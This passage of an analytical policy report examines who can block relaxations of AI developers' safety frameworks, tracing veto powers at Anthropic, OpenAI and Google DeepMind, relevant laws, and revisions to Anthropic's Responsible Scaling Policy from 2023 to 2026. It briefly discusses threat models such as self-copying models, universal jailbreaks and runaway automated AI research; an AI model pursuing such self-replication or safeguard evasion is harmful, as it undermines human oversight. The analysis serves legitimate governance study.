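Countries that had an independent budget watchdog before 2011 scored about 20 percentage points higher than those that set one up later. The watchdogs may have improved compliance, but countries that already cared about balanced budgets may also have created watchdogs sooner.

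### Whether the 3% limit changed deficits

A pass rate can't show whether a rule had any effect. A government that would have run a deficit of 8% without the limit, but runs one of 4% because of it, still fails the test. The International Monetary Fund paper that described the limit as a "magnet", *Bunching at 3 Percent* (Caselli and Wingender, 2018), estimated what deficits would have been without the rule.

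They used data on EU members and candidates from 1970 to 2017. A simple comparison would mislead, because countries that adopted the limit were richer and differed in other ways from those that had not. So Caselli and Wingender first estimated how likely each country was to adopt the rule in a given year, based on its past deficits, debt, income, inflation and other characteristics. They then gave more weight to observations without the rule that looked like those of countries about to adopt it:

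weight = *p* / (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the estimated probability of adoption. An observation with a probability of 75% counts three times, while one with 20% counts as a quarter of an observation. The weighted group approximates the EU without a deficit limit.

With the rule in place, the share of budgets between a deficit of 4.3% of GDP and a surplus of 3.3% was about 20 percentage points higher than in the weighted comparison group. About 86% of this increase came from fewer deficits above 4.3%, and the rest from fewer surpluses above 3.3%, a reduction that was not statistically significant. The rule improved budget balances by 1.5% of GDP on average, and by about 3.1% of GDP among the largest deficits, which suggests that the limit restrained governments even when they exceeded it.

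These results depend heavily on the weighting. Before weighting, deficits averaged 2.7% of GDP with the rule and 3% without it. Many countries also adopted the limit when they joined the EU, so Caselli and Wingender had to assume that membership had no other important effect on budgets. Budgets became more common across a range almost eight points wide, so the study does not show that governments aimed for exactly 3%.

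The study also uses the deficits that governments reported, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the creative accounting that von Hagen and Wolff detected. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because they estimate that each point of hidden borrowing lowers the reported deficit by about a quarter of a point. At that rate, hidden borrowing would have to rise by about 6% of GDP a year to produce an improvement of 1.5%.

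The Fiscal Board's staff found a similar effect with a different number. After 2011, the Commission treated a country as broadly compliant if it missed its structural or spending target by up to 0.5% of GDP. Among countries that missed these targets, the average shortfall then moved towards 0.5%, as if governments were treating the margin as part of their allowance.

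## Who can block a change to an AI safety framework

An AI developer writes its own safety framework, and in most cases its managers or directors can rewrite it without outside consent, whereas changing the 3% limit required the consent of every euro government. But people inside and outside a company may still have some power to block a relaxation, by stopping a change to the framework's text, rejecting a finding that a model is below a threshold, or stopping a release.

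Managers can often bypass someone who holds only one of these powers. If a committee can stop the release of any model above a threshold, the managers can raise the threshold or judge that the model is below it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that many frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision or who has a veto. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%, although a company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Anthropic did best overall, with 34%, and was the only company to describe in detail a role like chief risk officer. The scores measure what the documents promise, which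 may differ from what the companies do.

### Anthropic's managers and board

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from July 2026, changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The board of directors approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors. The board can refuse a change, but the Trust can only give its opinion.

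Anthropic also promises to publish each new version, with a list of changes, on or before the day it takes effect. Because it can publish on the same day, outsiders may have no chance to object in advance.

The same two managers, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's staff draft a Risk Report on the risks of the company's models and the safeguards against them. The two managers judge whether the assessment is adequate, decide what to develop or release, and then send their decision to the board and the Trust. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", and so could relax a threshold by reinterpreting it. The board could overrule the managers through its ordinary authority, but the policy does not require them to ask the board first.

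#### When the board and the Trust must both approve

The policy's one exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This gives the Trust its only direct veto over a finding about risk.

Managers need approval from the board and the Trust if they argue that AI poses a high risk but their own model adds little to it. They can avoid this requirement by arguing that the risk is low in absolute terms, which needs only their own approval. Both arguments may look reasonable in Karnofsky's grey zone, where the evidence is inconclusive. The policy also doesn't say who decides whether marginal risk played a "major role".

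The veto applies to reports, which Anthropic doesn't publish with every model. For a much more capable model released between reports, the policy requires a separate risk analysis but does not mention approval by the board or the Trust. A drafter could make the veto cover releases by attaching it to the decision to release a model.

The board can also remove the veto over the Trust's objection, because the requirement for the Trust's approval is part of the policy, and the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy. One more sentence requiring the Trust's consent to any change that reduces its powers would prevent this.

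#### Outside reviewers and staff

Since April 2026 the Trust has had the power to approve the outside experts who review Risk Reports and to request a review itself. Otherwise a full review is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research, and if the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust can each declare that the public version leaves out too much.

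Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see the report with almost nothing removed, and they may publish their disagreements, including concerns about the company's conduct, as long as they protect confidential information. They cannot block a decision, and their comments may come too late to influence it. Anthropic can send them the report up to a week after it goes to the board and the Trust, and it asks for comments within 30 days, so a review that keeps to this schedule could arrive 37 days after the board and the Trust received the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished earlier.

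At least 200 employees see the complete report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. At least one director must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. These arrangements make a weak assessment harder to hide, but they don't give employees a vote on it.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give people with no financial interest in the company a say in who runs it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The Trust holds Class T stock, a special class that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors.

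Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was originally designed to choose one of the company's five directors, then two and finally three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). It now elects four of seven (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026).

The Trust could use these appointments to resist a weaker safety policy. Suppose all seven directors vote and a simple majority decides. If the four directors chosen by the Trust oppose a change, it fails by four votes to three. But these directors are not bound to vote as the Trust wishes, and if one of them sides with the other three, the change passes. The Trust could then replace that director, and the new board could restore the old text. By then the weaker policy would have taken effect, and the company might have released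 a model under it.

Replacing a director is also a drastic response to a dispute over one clause. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to elect directors willing to do so.

#### Whether the stock-market listing changed the Trust's powers

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Trust kept its right to elect a majority of the board but still has no vote on most other shareholder matters.

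The listing changed who holds power alongside the Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes a single share held by its seven co-founders that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Public shareholders therefore can't elect a director against the founders' wishes. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not control it alone.

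Who can override the Trust also appears to have changed. Originally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rose as the Trust gained seats. Fortune (2026) called the investors' power to end the arrangement a "kill switch". Mowshowitz (2026), who writes commentary on AI developers, read the registration statement and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

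If he is right, outside investors can no longer remove this check on the company by themselves, but the people whose work it is supposed to check can. Many of them own shares and would gain from a faster release. But they may care more about safety than an investment fund would, and the founders need the employees' support. Mowshowitz also doubts that the Trust will act on safety specifically, because he thinks it looks like a body for good general corporate governance.

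The balance will shift again when the founders leave. Libnanews reported that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, their special share generally lapses after another 450 days. The Trust would then keep its majority, and ordinary shareholders would elect the other directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms. The board now has a safety and risk committee, but version 3.4 of the safety policy gives it no power to approve or refuse anything.

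### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company staff, assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. Changes to the framework follow the same process, so the group can advise on relaxing the framework but cannot block the change.

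The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to turn its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests, but the attorneys general required OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security issues.

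The attorneys general also required the Safety and Security Committee to remain part of the non-profit, with the power to halt a release even if OpenAI's thresholds allow it. This power is stronger than the Trust's veto at Anthropic in one respect, because the committee can still halt a model's release if OpenAI's managers raise a threshold or find that the model is below it. The condition did not give the attorneys general a vote on the framework itself, so OpenAI can change the text without asking them.

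OpenAI can't remove this condition by amending its framework, but it could ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. A critic quoted by Fortune said he would not be surprised if OpenAI did this if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. The two officials would then have to decide whether to give up a safeguard while a very large share sale depended on their decision.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company would prepare a response plan when a model reached an early-warning level for a dangerous ability. The plan would go for approval to bodies "such as" the company's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The phrase "such as" left the company to decide which of them had to approve. All three were internal, so any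 refusal would have come from within Google.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The state cannot refuse the change, and the law does not require an outside audit of the framework.

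The 30-day deadline for publishing a changed framework starts when the change takes effect. A developer could weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new terms on 2 March and publish the new text on 31 March. Until then, outsiders would be judging the model by a framework that no longer applied. If developers had to publish changes 30 days before they took effect, employees, customers and legislators would have time to object, but they would still have no power to block the changes.

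The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The penalty applies only to promises still in the framework, so a developer that expects to break one can avoid the fine by first removing that promise and explaining why.

Anthropic can also limit its exposure because it handles SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its main safety policy. The $1 million fines may therefore not apply to the commitments in the main policy, and Anthropic may be able to weaken those commitments without triggering the 30-day duty. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, criticised the compliance framework as weaker and said it contained no binding terms on models used inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, who reproduced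 the exchange, Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It does not require a regulator's consent for a new framework.

The EU has more power over models. Under its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act, developers assess their frameworks at least once a year. They record how and why they changed the text and give the EU's AI Office the updated version within five business days of confirming it. This version doesn't have the redactions a developer may make for the public, so the AI Office can see changes that outsiders can't, but developers don't need its approval to make them.

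But the Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself and to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer could therefore relax its framework without permission and still be unable to sell the resulting model in Europe. Because the Commission's power doesn't depend on the developer's own thresholds, it is harder to avoid by rewriting them.

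### The pledges of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. The news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to this without waiting for others, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same. Such evaluators could see evidence that never appears in a published report, including disagreement over whether a model crossed a threshold. Amodei proposed that they assess a company's safety practices and risk controls, but not that they be able to overrule its managers.

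Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is in effect but voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor's criticism could embarrass a company, but it would not stop a release.

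On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would go much further. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or commercial release if the risks were unacceptable. The law would also require the evaluators inside companies, and it would forbid models beyond set capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. If legislators wrote those thresholds into the law, a company could no longer relax them by itself.

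None of this is law. Critics have also questioned how firmly Anthropic supports a government veto. Calvin objected that a draft bill the company had shared with Congress would override much state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but said he had argued publicly in June for a government power to block releases, when the idea was much less popular.

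Anthropic has meanwhile taken some steps alone. It moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. It will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. Both measures are voluntary, and Amodei said that voluntary commitments are not sufficient.

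### Which powers each actor has

The table shows the powers described in the frameworks, laws and pledges. It leaves out a board's general authority to overrule its managers.

| Actor | Change to the framework's text | Finding that a threshold is not reached | Release of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Propose it | Make it | Decide |
| Anthropic's board | Can refuse | Can refuse a report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Only through that report |
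| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Gives an opinion | Can refuse a report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Only through that report |
| Anthropic's outside reviewers | No power | Can publish disagreement | No power |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | Recommends | Recommends |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees; the board can reverse | Oversees; the board can reverse | Can halt |
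| Google DeepMind's councils (February 2025) | Unclear | Unclear | Can refuse a response plan, if asked to approve it |
| California's attorney general | Can seek a fine if the developer doesn't publish it | Can seek a fine if the developer broke its framework | No power under SB 53 |
| European Commission | No power to refuse | Can evaluate the model itself | Can require restriction, withdrawal or recall |
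| Embedded evaluators (pledged) | No power | Can examine the evidence | No power |
| Auditors under the White House accord (voluntary) | No power | No enforceable power | No power |
| Regulators under Amodei's proposal (not law) | Not specified | Could require independent tests | Could block |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, Anthropic's outside reviewers, the embedded evaluators and the accord's auditors have no veto. The companies' employees have none either, except the managers who make these decisions. No public authority in the table can currently refuse a change to a framework's text.

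## Checking a revised framework: Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Nobody outside Anthropic can block a change to its safety policy, so outsiders can only compare the versions and judge the changes. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. It gives its reasons for most of the changes in a log at the end of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

### Five questions about a revision

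1. Would a model or practice that breached the old text pass the new one? If so, the change is a relaxation, whatever the holder calls it. It helps to try a real case, such as a deadline the holder has just missed. The question also works in reverse, because anything that passed the old text and breaches the new one shows that the holder tightened the rule.

2. How near was the threshold when it changed? A holder gains little at first from loosening a distant threshold. Nearness is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove bad faith, since people also learn most about a threshold as they approach it.

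3. Does the stated reason cite new evidence on risk, or only cost and feasibility? A trial showing that an ability is less dangerous than people feared supports a looser threshold. A missed deadline shows only that the deadline was hard to meet.

4. What did the holder put in its place? The replacement may be an equivalent rule, a vaguer one, a plan or nothing.

5. Who approved it? Anthropic's current rules require the board's approval, but the log doesn't record who approved each earlier version or whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust objected, so outsiders can't answer this question for a particular change.

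### October 2024: testing rules and self-copying models

The first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. Existing models were at ASL-2, and more dangerous ones would need ASL-3 protections. A year later Anthropic rewrote many of the rules for deciding when a model had reached the next level.

| Rule in 2023 | Rule from October 2024 | Anthropic's reason |
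|---|---|---|
| A model able to copy itself and survive on its own needs stronger safeguards | That ability prompts more testing and faster preparation of safeguards | At the levels first considered, the ability doesn't call for ASL-3 |
| Full assessment every three months | Every six months | Teams were testing often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods |
| Tests establish a 6x buffer | Informal estimates of how further scaling will change the results | Nobody can yet predict the right buffer with confidence |
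| 1% of compute goes to elicitation | Elicitation matches the effort expected of real adversaries | Specific methods may go out of date |
| Tests specified in advance | An affirmative case that the model is far enough from the threshold | The best tests change often, and fixed tests may miss risks or be too cautious |

The 6x buffer was a gap in effective compute between the model being tested and the dangerous level. Anthropic had to repeat its assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model that only just met the buffer could grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 (6/4) below the dangerous level.

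When it published the new rules, Anthropic also admitted that it had not fully met the old ones. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. In one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the 6x buffer. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance.

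The late evaluation and the missing buffer both breached the old rules but would have complied with the new ones, so both changes were relaxations. Anthropic justified them on the grounds of the quality and feasibility of testing, and offered no evidence that models were less dangerous. It doubled the interval, although a two-week grace period would have covered the three-day delay.

Anthropic's case for dropping the buffer is stronger, because a numerical buffer gives false assurance if nobody can measure it. But Anthropic wrote that quantitative predictions might become necessary later, and it set no date for bringing a number back.

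Anthropic originally chose the self-copying trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It changed the trigger because it decided that these abilities were less dangerous than the trigger implied, though it cites no test or trial in the log to support this judgement.

Replacing specified tests with an affirmative case made the policy stricter, because Anthropic now had to argue that a model was safely below the threshold instead of waiting for a test to show that it wasn't. It also made the policy looser, because the board no longer had to approve the tests in advance and outsiders could no longer know beforehand which results would count.

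The same revision brought some clear improvements. Anthropic added the threshold for AI research, began compiling reports on capabilities and safeguards, and provided for internal critics and outside experts to comment on its assessments.

### March and May 2025: the weeks before ASL-3

Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It withdrew this promise on 31 March 2025. On 22 May, it activated ASL-3 protections for the first time, so the tests for ASL-4 would have been due at about that time.

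Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in distinct groups, and that sorting them into levels added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This promise is weaker, because a company can reconsider a list without adding to it. But in the same version, Anthropic defined a new threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

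Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, eight days before activating it. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. A security system that could not stop a skilled employee acting alone would have failed the standard on 13 May and passed it on 22 May. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision to a footnote and added no replacement requirement.

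ASL-3 is meant to prevent large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic argued that they were more likely to gain access to one through a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing a model.

The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic also cited no new evidence, and it could have made the same argument in October 2024, when it last revised the list of attackers. The log doesn't record whether Anthropic's security would have met the earlier standard.

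### February 2026: the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold, or if the company had put the required safeguards in place and completed a follow-up assessment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind.

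Version 3.0 removed that requirement, the largest relaxation in the policy's history. A developer that trained a model past the next threshold without the matching safeguards would have breached the old policy, but under the new one it can usually continue if it publishes an account of the risks and its reasons.

Two weeks before the change, Anthropic was close to one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. The company had already begun publishing reports on that risk, so it was not trying to escape this duty. Only the higher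 thresholds could have forced a pause.

Anthropic's main reason was that its rivals might not pause too. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. This argument is about competition and is not evidence that the models were less dangerous than Anthropic had believed.

The new policy also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For two thresholds, novel biological and chemical weapons and automated AI research, the recommendations include RAND's SL4, which means security against the routine operations of leading state hackers. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. Its own security plan for automated research is to complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects, which it could do without reaching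 SL4.

Anthropic did keep its existing safeguards. It still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons.

### What replaced the promise to pause

#### Risk Reports

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already reported on. It describes what the models can do, how they could cause catastrophic harm and which safeguards are in place. Anthropic must also state whether a model has crossed a threshold, whether the safeguards meet the industry-wide recommendations, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. If a model poses a significant risk, Anthropic must acknowledge this even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

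Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind, so outsiders can learn about dangerous models that the company has not released.

In July 2026 Anthropic changed the rules for these reports. A report now covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so it can omit a model released 20 days before. Anthropic wanted time to be thorough without having to add last-minute developments. It also now has to share the complete report with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff with regular clearance, and cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Both changes modestly relax the rules. In return, Anthropic must disclose when it has removed material from the public version, which it was already doing.

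Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including a change to the threshold for automated research. This helps readers notice when a company has changed the standard it reports against.

#### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Roadmap sets dated goals for safety work. Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because the company can't achieve it. Readers can check this in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), which lists former goals with the reasons for each change.

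The results so far are mixed. Anthropic planned to build an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. It finished the system almost three months early. In Anthropic's own comparison on biological weapons filters, the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 cases.

Another goal was to study how the company would work under extreme security, including isolated networks. Ten days before the 15 May deadline, Anthropic postponed the first phase to 30 September so that staff could work on broader security improvements. It says it broadly achieved the goal by the new date, but it gave less attention to physical security than planned.

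A third goal was for Anthropic to check samples of its training data against Claude's Constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, and to thoroughly test its own arguments that the models were safe. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after the target date. It had tested the arguments less extensively than intended, and had stopped the routine data checks because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

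That last reason is better than an appeal to cost because it is evidence about usefulness. But the retirement shows how Anthropic can weaken its commitments without editing the policy. In a footnote, the company explains that its plan for each threshold only summarises commitments made elsewhere, many of them in the Roadmap. Anyone checking a revision therefore has to compare versions of the Roadmap as well.

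#### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, mostly those involving "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
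| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The list leaves out the most likely situation in a close race, where a rival has an equally capable model with weak safeguards. Anthropic then has no lead to use up and no uniformly careful group of competitors to match, so one careless company is enough to release it from the promise to delay.

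The standard of proof also favours going ahead. Anthropic has to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it expects to often lack the information to decide. It could instead have assumed that it was in the lead until evidence showed otherwise.

One argument for this arrangement is that it gives companies a reason to publish evidence of their safeguards, because a competitor that can see the evidence is then committed to matching those safeguards. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations. It had always been free to do so, and it made this explicit in April 2026.

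### A biological weapons threshold that moved both ways

In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The earlier wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons potentially far more damaging than COVID-19.

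Under the new wording, a model has to replace scarce human expertise. It must let a well-resourced team design and deploy a weapon from start to finish when the team would otherwise have needed to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon's potential consequences now only have to be comparable to those of COVID-19.

Anthropic raised the ability a model needs to cross the threshold and lowered the harm the weapon must cause. A model that greatly helps an expert team with a weapon far worse than COVID-19 would have crossed the old threshold, but it doesn't cross the new one if the team still needs the specialist. A model that completely replaces the specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 crosses only the new threshold. Anthropic says the change better reflects the threat it is concerned about, and the log contains no further evidence.

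### How the threshold for automated AI research changed

Anthropic has revised this threshold four times since adding it in October 2024. The table shows the main wording of each version.

| Version | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two separate levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating effective scaling |
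| February 2026 | Includes AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| April 2026 | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the rate of progress expected without significant help from AI |
| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI |

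Since April, a doubling has counted only if research automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of it and the trend points towards further acceleration.

#### What "double the rate of progress" means

Anthropic illustrates a doubling in the rate of progress with effective compute. Suppose that each year developers use three times as much computation and better algorithms make that computation three times as effective. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 a year. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of this growth into one, so effective compute would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a single year.

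Because growth of this kind multiplies, doubling a rate of 9x a year gives 81x a year, not 18x. An 18x increase is only about 1.3 years of progress at the old rate, so a threshold of "18x" would be much lower than one of "double the rate of progress".

AI can speed up the search for better algorithms more easily than the construction of data centres. If computation still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 81 / 3 = 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. If AI only doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, effective compute would grow by a factor of 3 × 9 = 27. That is a year and a half of overall progress, which would not meet the threshold.

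Researchers' productivity is a separate measure from the pace of model improvement. When METR studied Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The models were improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before. The productivity estimates came from informal polls and interviews and may well be too high, but even a much lower figure would leave a large gap.

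#### The April and July changes

Anthropic made the April change partly because readers could have taken the February wording to mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. The April wording specifies faster progress. Anthropic announced that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, but acknowledged in the log that it involved "some substantive changes".

One of these was the baseline. The February version compared progress with a fixed period, 2018 to 2024, while the April version compares it with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were making no significant contribution. Nobody can observe that rate, so the threshold now has the same weakness as a limit on the structural deficit.

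The July change made the threshold harder to cross. As an invented example, suppose progress without AI once reached 10 points a year but would now have slowed to 5, and AI keeps it at 10. Under the April wording, 10 is double the expected 5, so progress meets that part of the test. Under the July wording, progress would also have to reach 20, double the earlier rate without AI.

Anthropic argued that in such a case the trend might continue, because other factors would keep offsetting the acceleration from AI. It wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That reason is coherent, but a company in this position would still depend on AI for half of its progress, and would need to worry about whether its staff understood and controlled that work even if the total speed had not changed.

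The additional baseline can also rise. If a period of faster progress spans at least three generations of models and Anthropic attributes it to causes other than AI, that faster rate becomes the baseline that future progress has to double. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that Anthropic was fairly confident in the August report that the 2025 speed-up came from causes other than AI.

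In July Anthropic also began requiring that the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. Under the April wording, it was enough that the trend "could lead" to it.

#### How near Anthropic was

Anthropic has published figures on its use of AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company's typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and AI wrote 80% of the company's code. These figures measure the work that goes into research, so they can't show whether progress has doubled.

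The August Risk Report put the acceleration in progress at less than a factor of two as of 15 July, one week after Anthropic had made the threshold harder to cross.

METR reviewed this part of the report with access to the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

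METR published a broader assessment on the same day, 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

These estimates allow a rough check of the two baselines. If the earlier rate of progress is 1, the actual rate was 1.9, and AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, the rate would have been about 1.18, so the actual rate was about 1.6 times the rate expected without AI (1.9 / 1.18). At the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives just over 2. On these figures, the April baseline was harder to meet than the one added in July, so adding the July baseline would not have changed the result.

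The change from "could lead" in April to "seems likely to lead" in July may have mattered more. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as saying that the pace "could, by default, accelerate further". That would satisfy the April wording on this point, but not necessarily the July wording.

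The July revision therefore relaxed the threshold when Anthropic was very close to it. Anthropic's stated reason was that it had a clearer idea of what the threshold should detect. There is no sign that the change let Anthropic avoid a duty, because the company declared the threshold met four months later.

### November 2026: Anthropic declares the threshold met

In the documents for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment filed on 10 November, it said it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

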